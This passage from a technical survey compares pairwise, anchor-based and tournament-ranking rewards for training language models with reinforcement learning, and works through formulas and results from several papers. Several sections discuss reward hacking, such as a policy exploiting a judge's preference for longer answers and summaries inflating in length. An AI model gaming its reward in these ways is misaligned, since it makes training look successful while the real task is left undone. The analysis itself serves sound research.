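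Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, tested how strong the reference should be. Their task was long-form writing, and their main policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already fine-tuned for it. The judge was Qwen-Plus, a larger commercial model, which wrote a short explanation and then a verdict. A win over the reference earned 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. They kept each set of references fixed throughout training and measured the result on WritingBench, this time scored out of 100:

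| Source of the references | Score after training |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The policy itself | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available answer to each prompt | 82.51 |

Training with the best available answers as references left the policy worse than when it started. Lei and colleagues say that training became unstable because wins were too rare early on. Rewards that were always 0 would have been useless but fairly harmless, so the decline suggests that the policy learned from the judge's occasional mistakes or from unrepresentative wins. The paper's method of selecting prompts may have made things worse, because it favoured prompts on which the best answer was furthest ahead of the policy's own.

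They also say that the policy's own answers were too weak and soon saturated the reward. If so, this lowered the score very little. It is only 0.18 points below the score with Qwen-Plus references, which had a standard deviation of 0.23 across repeated evaluations. A reference that is about as good as the initial policy gives useful rewards early in training, before it becomes too easy to beat, while one that is far too strong may never give any.

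The full method in *Writing-RL* uses references of several strengths instead of choosing one. For every prompt, Lei and colleagues collected five answers, one from the starting policy and one each from Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, and sorted them from worst to best using grades from a separate model. They then selected 1,500 prompts from each of two datasets. Training on each prompt starts with its lowest-graded answer as the reference. If the policy's answer beats the reference, the next better answer becomes the reference for that prompt only. If it ties or loses, the reference stays the same.

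A single win is weak evidence that the policy has become better than a reference. A policy whose answer is only as good as the reference still wins about half the time by luck, and the algorithm can't go back to an easier reference. But the runs were too short for the policy to advance far. Each run took about 400 steps of 32 prompts, so each of the 3,000 prompts came up about four times. Even if the policy won every time, it would barely reach the fifth answer. The schedule may have helped largely by keeping the strongest references out of most comparisons.

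Lei and colleagues trained mainly with PPO and scored the policies on three writing benchmarks, using other judges than in training:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned for writing | 82.17 | 84.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned for writing | 85.99 | 88.53 |
| Llama3.1-8B, fine-tuned for writing | 84.04 | 87.29 |

These scores are averages over the benchmarks, on which GPT-4o scored 85.60. With GRPO, the Qwen 7B model reached 84.51, about the same as with PPO. Fine-tuning it to imitate the high-quality references gave only 82.00, so the policy learned more from having its answers compared with good ones than from imitating them.

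They also compared the pairwise reward with a pointwise one, in which the judge graded each response alone. The pointwise reward raised the 7B model's WritingBench score only to 84.50, while comparisons with fixed Qwen-Plus references raised it to 86.98. The schedule made a smaller difference. Across the three benchmarks, the same model averaged 83.41 without a schedule, 83.83 with two preset stages of difficulty, and 84.49 with the method that replaces a reference after a win. The last two results have standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.37, so the gap between them could be noise.

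Preparing the data took about $609 in commercial model fees and 76 GPU hours. Each training run required about $54 in judge fees and eight GPUs for a day. A developer who wanted only one reference per prompt could leave out Claude 3.7, which accounted for more than half of the $609.

### A sample from a frozen model

A frozen model can also supply the references, and the obvious choice is a copy of the policy from before training. The policy wins about half of its comparisons at first and more as it improves, so the reward measures improvement since the start of training. For example, *Writing-RL* includes the policy's own answers in its comparison of fixed references.

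This is usually cheaper than buying answers from a stronger model. Wang and colleagues generated eight anchors for each prompt in about an hour on 16 GPUs, so generating one reference per prompt should take roughly an eighth of that compute. Later runs can reuse the same references. Wang and colleagues' total training time was 10.6 hours, compared with 10.5 for the baseline, which generated a new greedy reference at every step.

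Wang and colleagues also argue that a frozen source makes training more stable, and they offer a proof. For a single reference, the argument goes as follows. Let the policy generate both the response *o* and the reference *a*, and let $\mathbf{1}[o \succ a]$ be 1 if the response wins and 0 otherwise. The average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o,\,a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}[o \succ a]\big]$$

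The weights θ affect both texts, so the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[o \succ a]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[o \succ a]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary update, which makes winning responses more probable. The second arises only because the reference also comes from the policy, so it is zero when the source of references is frozen. Wang and colleagues conclude that drawing references from the current policy gives training a moving target, which makes the gradient noisier and training less stable.

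However, a training program treats the reward as a constant, so it doesn't compute the second term. Including that term would ruin the training, because it makes losing references more probable. Two responses from the same policy each win half the time, so if the judge never declares a tie, *J* is 1/2 whatever the weights are. Its gradient is then zero, so the two terms cancel exactly, and following the full gradient wouldn't improve the policy.

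The extra term therefore can't be what destabilises training, but the target still moves. Against a reference of quality 0.5, B gets a reward of 0.62. Once the reference has improved to 2.5, the same text gets 0.18. This matters less under GRPO than the proof suggests, because GRPO compares B only with responses judged against the same reference at the same step. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, the better of two responses has the higher probability of winning whatever the reference, so a moving reference can change the gap between their rewards but not their order. PPO is more vulnerable, since its second network learns to predict rewards and has to adjust as they change.

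A frozen reference has a clearer advantage when the judge is inconsistent. Suppose the judge prefers formal answers to chatty ones, chatty ones to terse ones, and terse ones to formal ones. A policy that competes with its own latest answers could cycle through these styles indefinitely, beating its previous answers each time without improving. With a frozen reference in one of these styles, the judge would at least reward the same style throughout.

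Drawing the reference at random from the group also adds noise, because the same response can get 1 or −1 depending on the draw. A stored reference removes this source of variation.

The experiments don't settle whether a frozen model is a better source of anchors than the current policy. *RRC* reports no run that changed only this. *Tournament Style RL* keeps a small, fixed set of reference answers of varying quality for each task, and a summary of the paper also credits the fixed references with keeping the scores stable. The summary reports better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks, but using several references could help whether or not they are fixed.

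### The case for a moving reference

The main argument for a moving reference is that the policy can't outgrow it. Jia and colleagues considered using a good response from an earlier round as the reference for the next, but rejected the idea because the policy improved so quickly that the old response soon became too weak. They give no measurements, so it isn't clear how soon this happened or how much it mattered. In *Writing-RL*, using the policy's own answers as references lowered performance only slightly, which suggests that outgrowing the reference may not matter much in a run of a few hundred steps, though more prompts would saturate in longer runs.

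A second argument is that a changing target is harder to exploit. *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports that its method reduced reward hacking in this way and kept improving beyond 1,000 steps, while other methods stalled or collapsed within a few hundred. But the method changed the grading criteria, so the result is weak evidence about changing the reference.

A moving reference could prolong some kinds of reward hacking. Suppose the judge favours long answers. Against a fixed reference, the policy can win by writing more, but once every response wins, bare verdicts no longer reward extra length. If the reference comes from the group, it grows longer as the responses do, so the policy is always rewarded for writing a longer response than the others in the group. The policy keeps learning under a moving reference, but it may partly be learning to exploit a weakness of the judge.

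### What to log, and when to replace the reference

The most direct sign of saturation is the share of groups in which the judge gives every response the same reward. The program should compute this share before adding any reward for format. Otherwise, if every response in a group loses and one also breaks the format rules, the group would look informative, although the policy can learn only about formatting from it. Exact ties are rare when the rewards are probabilities, so the standard deviation within each group is more useful there. In the running example, it would have shown the drop from 0.24 to 0.04.

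A win rate against the reference near 0 means that the reference is too strong, and a rate near 1 means that it is too weak. If eight responses each have the same independent chance of winning, the share of groups with identical verdicts is 0.8% at a win rate of 50%, 17% at 80%, 43% at 90% and 66% at 95%. Training signal is therefore lost faster and faster as the win rate rises, so it is sensible to act before the rate reaches 90%.

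However, the average win rate over all prompts can be misleading. If the policy always wins on half the prompts and always loses on the other half, the average is 50%, which looks ideal, but the policy learns nothing. The program should track each prompt's win rate and replace references one prompt at a time, as *Writing-RL* does.

With GRPO, the decision to change the reference can be based on the whole group's results. A cautious rule would move to a stronger reference when at least seven of eight responses win on two successive visits to the prompt, and to a weaker one when at most one of them does. These thresholds are a matter of judgement. *Writing-RL* moves to a stronger reference after a single win, and BRPO drops a prompt for the current step when fewer than a quarter or more than three quarters of the group beat the reference. If no stronger reference is available, using a new sample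 from the current policy as the reference will usually bring the win rate back to about half.

Replacing the reference lowers the win rate even though the policy is no worse. If the reference changes at every step, the win rate is almost useless for measuring progress. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which scores each response against others in its group, uses the reward curve only to check that the computation is working and evaluates the policy with outside tests. Wang and colleagues also measured progress separately. They saved a copy of the policy every 100 steps, compared each copy's answers to 500 validation prompts with GPT-4o's answers, and selected the copy that did best.

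## Ranking the sampled responses against each other

The judge needs no reference response if it compares the policy's responses with one another. Wang and colleagues do this in self-competitive ranking (SCR), one of the two methods in *RRC*. For each prompt, the policy samples eight responses, and the judge gives a verdict on each of the 28 pairs. The two responses in a pair are shown in random order because many judges favour one position. Each response's reward is the number of others it beat multiplied by α, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.1. Rewards therefore range from 0 for a response that loses all seven comparisons to 0.7 for one that wins them all. The calculation doesn't use the probabilities of the verdicts, so near-certain probabilities do no harm.

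Wang and colleagues describe the computation as growing like *m* log *m* for a group of *m* responses, but the number of pairs is *m*(*m* − 1)/2, which grows with the square of the group size. Eight responses make 28 pairs, while a sorting program that treated every verdict as correct could order them with at most 17 comparisons. Comparing all the pairs makes the result less fragile, because one wrong verdict changes two win counts by one each, whereas in a sort it can misplace a response by several positions. With the extra calls, training took 13.2 hours instead of 10.5.

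In the running example, A to D have qualities 2, 1, 0 and −1. If the judge makes no errors, A wins three comparisons, B two, C one and D none. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation 1.12, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These match the ideal advantages, but only because the qualities in the example are evenly spaced.

### What happens to the gaps

Suppose that B is almost as good as A, with a quality of 1.9 instead of 1. A judge that makes no errors still prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, so the rewards don't change:

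| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | 1.9 | 0 | −1 |
| Ideal advantage | 1.00 | 0.92 | −0.57 | −1.35 |
| Wins with an error-free judge | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage from these wins | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Average wins with a noisy judge | 2.36 | 2.29 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Advantage from the average wins | 1.01 | 0.93 | −0.61 | −1.33 |

With the error-free judge, B gets half the advantage it should have, and A gets a third too much. The order is right, but the rewards don't reflect how close A and B are.

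Wang and colleagues nevertheless claim that win counts satisfy their second requirement, that gaps between rewards should be proportional to gaps in quality. They argue that a much better response will beat more competitors, while two responses of similar quality will have similar win counts. The last two rows of the table show when this is true. The noisy judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it prefers A to B only 52% of the time. Over many judgements, A and B average nearly the same number of wins, and the resulting advantages are close to ideal.

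In a single group, however, the claim fails whenever no verdict contradicts the others. One response then has *m* − 1 wins, the next has *m* − 2, and so on down to 0, whatever their qualities. The difference between two responses' win counts therefore depends only on how many responses rank between them. Take a group with seven almost equally good responses and one terrible one. The ideal advantages are 0.38 for each good response and −2.65 for the terrible one. Advantages computed from the win counts instead range from 1.53 down to −1.09 for the good responses, and the terrible one gets −1.53. Training therefore discourages three good responses, one of them about 70% as strongly as the terrible one.

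Responses in a group can tie on wins only if the judge contradicts itself, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If all three also beat D, they have two wins each. Wang and colleagues' formula would give them equal rewards, but their published algorithm first puts the group in a strict order, with or without a step that repairs such cycles. It then rewards each response according to how many responses rank below it, so the eight responses in a group always receive rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7.

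Averaging rewards over many groups recovers some information about the size of the quality gaps. If two kinds of response are almost equally good, a noisy judge will sometimes rank one higher and sometimes the other, so their average rewards will be similar. This only works if the judge makes errors, and makes them more often when responses are closer in quality. A more accurate judge, or a majority vote over repeated judgements, brings the rewards closer to even spacing. In the earlier example of a single spelling mistake, the clean text would win nearly every time, so the average rewards would not reflect how small the difference is.

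### An average over references from the group

SCR is closely related to the reference-based reward that uses another response from the group. Suppose the program picks one of the other *m* − 1 responses at random as the reference for $o_i$ and gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Averaged over all the references it could have picked, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[o_i \succ o_j] = \frac{\text{number of wins of } o_i}{m-1}$$

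SCR scores each response by its win count against the other responses in the group, divided by a constant. Comparing every pair removes the noise that comes from picking a single reference, but in a group of 16 it raises the number of comparisons from 15 to 120.

SCR therefore has the strengths and weaknesses of a moving reference. The competing responses improve as the policy does, but the policy may keep exploiting a weakness of the judge, such as a preference for long answers. Unlike a reward based on a single reference, SCR never saturates, because a strict order always has a best and a worst response.

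### What a ranking leaves out

Every comparison produces exactly one win, so the total number of wins in a group is always *m*(*m* − 1)/2. The group's mean reward is

$$\frac{\alpha}{m} \cdot \frac{m(m-1)}{2} = \frac{\alpha(m-1)}{2}$$

With eight responses and α at 0.1, the mean reward is 0.35 throughout training. The reward curve stays flat even if the policy improves greatly or collapses, so a developer needs a separate test to see any progress.

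Ranking gives the best response in a bad group the same reward as the best response in an excellent one. This matters less under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward and would discard information about the group's overall quality anyway. Reinforcing the least bad response usually still improves the policy. Overall quality is still useful for other purposes, such as finding prompts that are too hard for the policy or noticing that every response has the same serious fault.

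A strict order separates responses even when they are equally good. If a scoring model gives eight responses the same score, GRPO skips the group. If a judge has to pick a winner from every pair, it still produces an order, and the advantages range from 1.53 to −1.53. This does no harm when the eight texts are identical, because they all have the same gradient and the advantages add up to zero, so the updates cancel. But if the texts are worded differently, their gradients differ, and the policy moves towards whichever wording happened to win. Over many groups, these movements should average out if the verdicts are random, but they add up if the judge slightly favours an irrelevant feature, such as a friendly opening.

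If the judge could declare a tie, with each response getting half a win, it would not have to pick a winner between responses it rates as equal. The total number of wins would stay the same, so the mean reward would still be constant.

### When the scaling constant matters

Under GRPO, α cancels when wins are the only reward. If a response also gets a format reward, α determines how much winning comparisons counts relative to following the format.

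Suppose that the response with the most wins in a group of eight breaks the format, and that the other seven follow it. Its advantage then depends strongly on α:

| α | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the best response if it breaks the format | −2.49 | −1.93 | 0.88 | 1.24 | 1.50 |

The sign changes at α = 0.25. Above that value, training reinforces the response despite its format.

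This only loosely explains why Wang and colleagues got worse results with α above 1, because the incentive in this example has already reversed at α = 0.5, where their results were still stable. Perhaps the policy broke the format too rarely for this to matter at first. Repeating the experiment with the policy that answers without reasoning, which gets no format reward, would test the explanation directly. If the format reward is responsible, the results should then be the same for every α.

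The constant also matters if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In their work on translation, Yang and colleagues leave out this division and scale the rewards to between 0 and 0.1, which they say makes the gradients smaller and training more stable.

### Rankings that keep some of the gaps

One way to preserve the gaps is to judge each pair several times and count every judgement. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this without a separate judge. In its main experiments, Qwen3-8B writes four responses to each prompt, then judges each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. A response's reward is the share of all 24 judgements that it wins. Each response takes part in only 12 judgements, so the maximum reward is 0.5.

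*SERL* describes this as the Copeland method, after a voting rule that counts how many opponents a candidate beats. A majority rule would turn four judgements of a pair into one verdict. *SERL* counts each judgement separately, so if the judge prefers A twice and B twice, each gets two wins. A response can have 0 to 12 wins instead of 0 to 3, so the rewards can show that two responses are close even in a single group. This works only if the judge is less consistent about close pairs.

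*SERL* scores responses by their wins, but counts a win only if the lengths of the two responses differ by less than 20%, and gives a shorter winner slightly more than a longer one. Without this rule, the policy's summaries grew to over 1,000 tokens within a few training steps, instead of staying at around 600. But an outstanding response that is 30% longer than each of the others gets 0, the same as a response that lost every comparison.

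Ou and colleagues also train the model as a judge. A judgement earns 1 if it agrees with the ranking obtained by combining all the judgements, and −1 if it disagrees. This encourages consistency, but a judge can be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, for example by always preferring the more formal text.

*SERL* raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval2 from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the reward for consistent judging, the win rate reached only 54.5%. Online-DPO and Meta-Rewarding, two other methods in which a model learns from its own judgements, reached 54.1% and 54.7%. In story writing, however, *SERL* practically tied with Online-DPO, winning 50.5% of their comparisons.

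These results show that win counts can improve a policy even when the policy is its own judge. They don't show that win counts are better than another reward from the same judge, because the competing methods also used different training algorithms. The study's only GRPO baseline rewarded summaries for sharing word sequences with a human-written summary. The resulting policy wrote summaries about a fifth as long as *SERL*'s and lost 99% of the comparisons.

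Another way to keep the gaps is to have the judge read the whole group and score each response. Yang and colleagues trained a reward model for translation that first compares the candidates in writing. It then ranks them, with ties allowed (such as A > B = C), and gives each candidate a score that must fit the ranking. For the second example, with B at 1.9, such a judge could give scores of 9, 9, 5 and 3. The advantages would be 0.96, 0.96, −0.58 and −1.35, which are close to ideal.

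Yang and colleagues trained the judge to predict the differences between translations' scores as well as their order. They used about 18,800 groups of two to four translations, annotated by Gemini-2.5-Pro. During reinforcement learning, the judge received a reward for the share of pairs it ranked correctly, including ties. It received a further reward for each pair based on the error in the difference between the two scores: 1 for no error, 0.6 for one point, 0.2 for two points and 0 for anything larger. If the scores contradicted the stated ranking, it received no reward.

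They then used several reward models to train the same 7-billion-parameter translation model. The table shows scores out of 100 from a separate judge, gpt-oss-120b. The last two columns are for difficult texts with idioms, slang and specialist terms.

| Reward used in training | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages | Difficult, Chinese to English | Difficult, English to Chinese |
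|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 | 80.8 | 74.3 |
| Discriminative model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Generative model, one translation at a time | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 | 84.3 | 46.4 |
| Generative model, whole group | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.4 |

The largest differences arise because the other reward models didn't penalize answers in English enough when the task called for another language, and the policies trained with them often gave such answers. For translation into English, where this problem can't occur, the group judge leads by about one point on ordinary texts and two or three on difficult ones.

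A judge that compares a translation in the wrong language with one in the right language can easily identify the better one. This only works if at least one candidate is in the right language. If all four were wrongly in English, a judge that only compares them might still give the best one a high score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest adding a measure of absolute quality.

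Scoring the whole group in one call also limits the group's size. The judge was trained on groups of at most four candidates, so the policy sampled four translations per prompt. Yang and colleagues warn that the judge's accuracy may fall in much larger groups.

### What even spacing contributes by itself

SCR differs from the reference-based baseline in two ways. It compares each response with seven others instead of one reference, and it spaces the rewards evenly. An experiment by Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO* (Group Ordinal Policy Optimization), changes only the numbers and leaves the comparisons out of it. A discriminative reward model scores eight responses as usual. The program then discards the scores and keeps their order. If $\rho_i$ is the rank of response *i*, with 1 for the best, its advantage is

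$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{m-1}$$

The best response gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are spaced evenly between them. The baseline is ordinary GRPO with the same reward model and the original scores.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to chat (UltraChat). At regular points in training, GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers. Averaged over all the reported checkpoints and sampling temperatures, the policy trained on ranks won this share of comparisons:

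| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Chat | 51% | 53% | 53% |

The policy trained on ranks also reached the best validation reward of ordinary GRPO in about half as many steps.

Even these modest gains may not be entirely due to even spacing, because the advantages in *GOPO* are also larger. Under GRPO, the mean of the squared advantages is always 1. In *GOPO*, it is

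$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} A_i^2 = \frac{4(m+1)}{3(m-1)}$$

which is 1.71 for a group of eight. A typical advantage is therefore about 31% larger. Choi and colleagues derive this formula themselves and connect it with faster training and faster drift from the starting policy. Some optimisers would cancel most of a constant factor like this, but larger advantages would still outweigh the penalty for drifting. Since the two policies were compared after the same number of steps, the one trained on ranks may simply have moved further. Dividing the ranks by their standard deviation would remove the difference, and would give exactly the advantages that GRPO computes from a strict SCR ranking.

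The results suggest that discarding the gaps does little harm when they come from a reward model. This is in tension with the requirement in *RRC* that rewards should reflect differences in quality. One explanation is that the gaps between a reward model's scores are too inaccurate to be useful. In the earlier example with rewards of 10, 1, 0 and −1, A's excessively high reward gave B a negative advantage, which ranking the four responses would have fixed. Accurate gaps would be worth keeping, but evenly spaced rewards may be better than rewards with inaccurate gaps.

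If evenly spacing the rewards improves a policy only slightly, most of SCR's gain over the reference-based reward probably comes from the additional comparisons. But *GOPO* started from a discriminative model's scores, and a reasoning judge's probabilities may be much worse. When four responses get 0.999, 0.997, 0.998 and 0.996, the gaps are probably meaningless. The order may be too, and even spacing can't correct that. Training with evenly spaced rewards, based on ranking the responses by their probability of beating the reference, would separate the two effects, but Wang and colleagues report no such run.

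## Using several references, and combining references with ranking

Anchor-guided ranking (AGR), the other method in *RRC*, compares each response with several references instead of one. Before training, a frozen reference policy writes *n* responses to every prompt, and these become the anchors $a_1, \dots, a_n$. During training, the judge compares each of the policy's responses with each anchor. The reward is the number of anchors the response beats, multiplied by α:

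$$r_i = \alpha \cdot \#\{\, k : o_i \succ a_k \,\}$$

Wang and colleagues used eight anchors and an α of 0.1 in their main experiments, so rewards ran from 0 to 0.8. If the judge votes several times on a comparison, a tie counts as a win for the response.

With a single anchor, AGR gives α for a win and 0 for a loss, which is the same as the reward for a bare verdict. As the number of anchors grows, the share of them that a response beats approaches its probability of beating a random answer from the frozen policy. Despite its name, AGR is a reference-based reward, because a response's reward depends on how it does against the anchors and not on the other responses in its group. The published algorithm sorts the group after computing the rewards, but the sorting doesn't change them.

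AGR's mean reward therefore rises with the policy's win rate against the frozen model, whereas the mean reward in self-competitive ranking (SCR) stays at 0.35 no matter how good the policy becomes. However, AGR can saturate once all the responses beat all the anchors.

### Gaps that survive an accurate judge

AGR can also preserve the gaps between responses better than SCR does. In the earlier example, B is almost as good as A. Suppose the judge makes no errors and the eight anchors have qualities from −1.25 to 2.25 in steps of 0.5.

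| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | 1.9 | 0 | −1 |
| Ideal advantage | 1.00 | 0.92 | −0.57 | −1.35 |
| Anchors beaten | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Advantage from AGR | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.58 | −1.35 |
| Advantage from SCR | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

A and B beat the same anchors, so they get the same reward. SCR would show that they are close only if the judge sometimes confused them.

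The result is this good because the example's anchors are evenly spaced. Real anchors are samples from a policy and probably cluster around its usual quality. With an accurate judge, AGR measures the percentage of the frozen policy's answers that a response beats. A small improvement in the crowded middle can move a response past several anchors, while a larger one near the top may move it past none. If all eight anchors had qualities between 0.2 and 0.8, A and B would beat all of them and C and D would beat none, so the eight anchors would separate the responses no better than one.

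### How many anchors are enough

Wang and colleagues varied the number of anchors in runs with a 3-billion-parameter judge, sampling either 8 or 16 responses per prompt. More anchors improved the policy, but with diminishing returns. Eight or 16 anchors were enough for a substantial gain, and with 256 the results levelled off or got slightly worse.

We would expect this levelling off from sampling statistics. If a response beats half of the frozen policy's answers, its measured win rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 with one anchor, 0.18 with eight, 0.13 with 16 and 0.03 with 256. Most of the drop comes from the first few anchors. Going from 16 to 256 lowers the standard deviation by only about 0.1 and takes 16 times as many comparisons, or 2,048 per prompt for a group of eight responses.

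The slight decline is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suspect that in such a large set many anchors resemble one another, so the extra comparisons are redundant. Redundant anchors would waste computation, but they shouldn't make the policy worse, because counting the same win several times leaves the relative sizes of the rewards much the same. The decline may instead come from the scaling factor. If α stayed at 0.1, a response could earn up to 25.6 from 256 anchors, compared with at most 1 for following the required format. SCR has the same range of rewards when α is about 3.7, and its results had already begun to fall by that value. Dividing the number of wins by *n* would rule this out. The decline was also small enough that it could be due to chance.

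### When anchors save comparisons

Wang and colleagues present AGR as the cheaper method for large groups, because it needs *mn* comparisons. Since SCR compares all *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, and not the *m* log *m* they state, AGR saves comparisons only if

$$mn < \frac{m(m-1)}{2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n < \frac{m-1}{2}$$

They derive the same condition in their appendix and describe it as typical in practice, but their main experiment doesn't meet it. With eight responses, *n* would have to be below 3.5, but they used eight anchors, so AGR needed 64 comparisons per prompt while SCR needed 28.

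Using eight anchors saves comparisons once a group has 18 responses (144 against 153). At 64 responses, it takes 512 comparisons instead of 2,016. The mistake about *m* log *m* makes this saving look smaller than it is. If SCR needed only *m* log₂ *m* comparisons, eight anchors would save comparisons only in groups of more than 256 responses.

Wang and colleagues report that AGR was also faster in their experiment, taking 10.6 hours compared with 13.2 for SCR, even though it made more than twice as many comparisons. Their program overlaps judging with other work, which may favour AGR. With AGR, it can send a response to the judge as soon as the policy finishes writing it, whereas with SCR it has to wait for both responses in a pair. The reported times aren't detailed enough to check whether this explains the difference.

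### A knockout seeded by a reference

A reference can also help rank a group without setting the rewards itself. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to arrange a knockout tournament. The paper trains agents that use search tools to plan trips or write research reports, and its judge reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its answer.

For a group of eight, the policy generates one response by greedy decoding and samples the other seven. The judge compares each sampled response with the greedy one and scores both. The greedy response's final score is its average over the seven comparisons. Sorting the eight scores gives each response a seed from 1 (best) to 8 (worst).

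The knockout then pairs seed 1 with seed 8, 2 with 7, 3 with 6, and 4 with 5. The winners go on to the next round until one response is left, which takes seven matches. Seeds 1 and 2 are in opposite halves of the draw, so they can only meet in the final. Responses that last longer rank higher, and the scores from their comparisons so far separate those that lost in the same round. If rank 0 is the best, the reward is

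$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{m-1}$$

These rewards are evenly spaced from 1 to 0, so GRPO computes the same advantages from them as from a strict SCR ranking. The reference affects the draw and some of the tie-breaks, but a response gets no reward for beating it.

Seeding matters because an unlucky draw can eliminate a good response early. If the draw were random and the judge made no errors, the two best responses would meet before the final with probability 3/7. The second-best would then finish third at best, or fifth at best if they met in the first round.

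Even with good seeds, a knockout is better at finding the best response than at ordering the others. Four of the eight responses lose in the first round, and only the judge's scores separate them. Each score comes from a comparison with a particular opponent, so a response that lost to seed 1 may look worse than an equally good one that lost to seed 4. Comparing all pairs avoids this because each response faces all the others.

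Zhang and colleagues found that, on their own travel-planning benchmark, the seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing all pairs (a win rate of 32.5% against 32.9%) with half the comparisons. The saving grows with group size. For 16 responses, the method needs 30 comparisons instead of 120. The win rate rose to 41.8% with 16 responses, although part of the gain presumably came from having twice as many responses to learn from.

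### Repeated tournaments without a reference

*Tournament-GRPO* repeats an unseeded tournament to even out the effect of random pairings. Each tournament starts with eight responses, and the program randomly pairs the remaining ones in every round. The judge reads each pair along with a list of criteria written for that prompt and picks a winner, which gets one point and advances. After seven matches, the champion has three points, the runner-up two, the two losing semi-finalists one each, and the other four none.

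One tournament leaves half of the group tied at zero, so the program runs several and adds up the points $s_i$. It then rescales the totals to lie between 0 and 1. With $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ for the lowest and highest totals in the group, the reward is

$$r_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero if all the totals are equal. A response gets another 1 for following the required format, which is as much as the whole gap between first and last place. If only the worst response follows the format, its reward is therefore at least as high as the best response's.

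The points also favour the winner strongly. If the judge makes no errors, we can work out what each response would average over many tournaments:

| Response, from best to worst | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average points per tournament | 3.00 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Advantage from these points | 2.32 | 0.61 | 0.14 | −0.21 | −0.46 | −0.64 | −0.80 | −0.96 |
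| Advantage from comparing all pairs | 1.53 | 1.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |

The best response is further ahead of the second than the second is ahead of the last. Training discourages the fourth-best response, although it is better than half of the group. Running more tournaments brings the rewards closer to these averages rather than spacing them evenly. The winner's large lead would suit a group with one outstanding response, but the points are the same when the top two are nearly equal, as long as the judge can still tell them apart. A judge that makes mistakes would narrow the lead.

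*Tournament-GRPO* also tested a version in which the judge reads four responses at a time and picks two. Each tournament ends after three calls, when two responses are left, and both get two points. Because no single tournament picks a winner, a response can outscore its closest rival only over several tournaments.

If repetition mainly reduced luck, more tournaments should give better policies. The results for the pairwise version, on a test of long research reports, don't show this:

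| Tournaments per group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after the first epoch | 42.4 | 51.0 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 |
| Score after the second epoch | 50.2 | 53.0 | 47.8 | 55.0 | 53.8 |

Three tournaments gave the best score after the first epoch (one pass through the training prompts) and the worst after the second. The paper takes this to mean that different tournament designs suit different stages of training. But each score comes from a single training run, and chance differences of several points between runs would produce the same pattern.

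### Placing responses on an ordered scale

AGR, ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO start afresh with each new group, even if the judge has already evaluated dozens of answers to the same prompt. *RankBuffer* (2026) keeps some of those answers. For each prompt, it stores a short list of anchors, called a buffer, ordered from worst to best. The first four anchors are the answers ranked seventh, fifth, third and first in Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt.

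The judge places each new response on this scale in a single call. It reads all the anchors in order and decides whether the response belongs below the lowest anchor, between two neighbouring ones, or above the highest. The paper calls this coarse ranking. If several responses land in the same interval, the judge orders them in one further call, the fine ranking. The program then joins the intervals into one ranking of the whole group.

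In the original example, A to D have qualities 2, 1, 0 and −1. Suppose the anchors have qualities −2, −0.5, 0.7 and 3. The judge uses four calls to place D between the first and second anchors, C between the second and third, and both A and B between the third and fourth. A fifth call decides between A and B. Comparing all pairs would take six calls, so this method saves only one call for a group of four, but it saves many more for a group of eight.

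The reward depends only on a response's place in the final order. If *q* counts the responses below it, from 0 to *m* − 1, then

$$r_i = -1 + \frac{2q_i}{m-1}$$

With eight responses, the worst gets a reward of −1, the best gets 1, and each place higher in the ranking adds 0.29. A response also gets 0.2 for following the format, so breaking the format lowers the reward less than dropping one place does.

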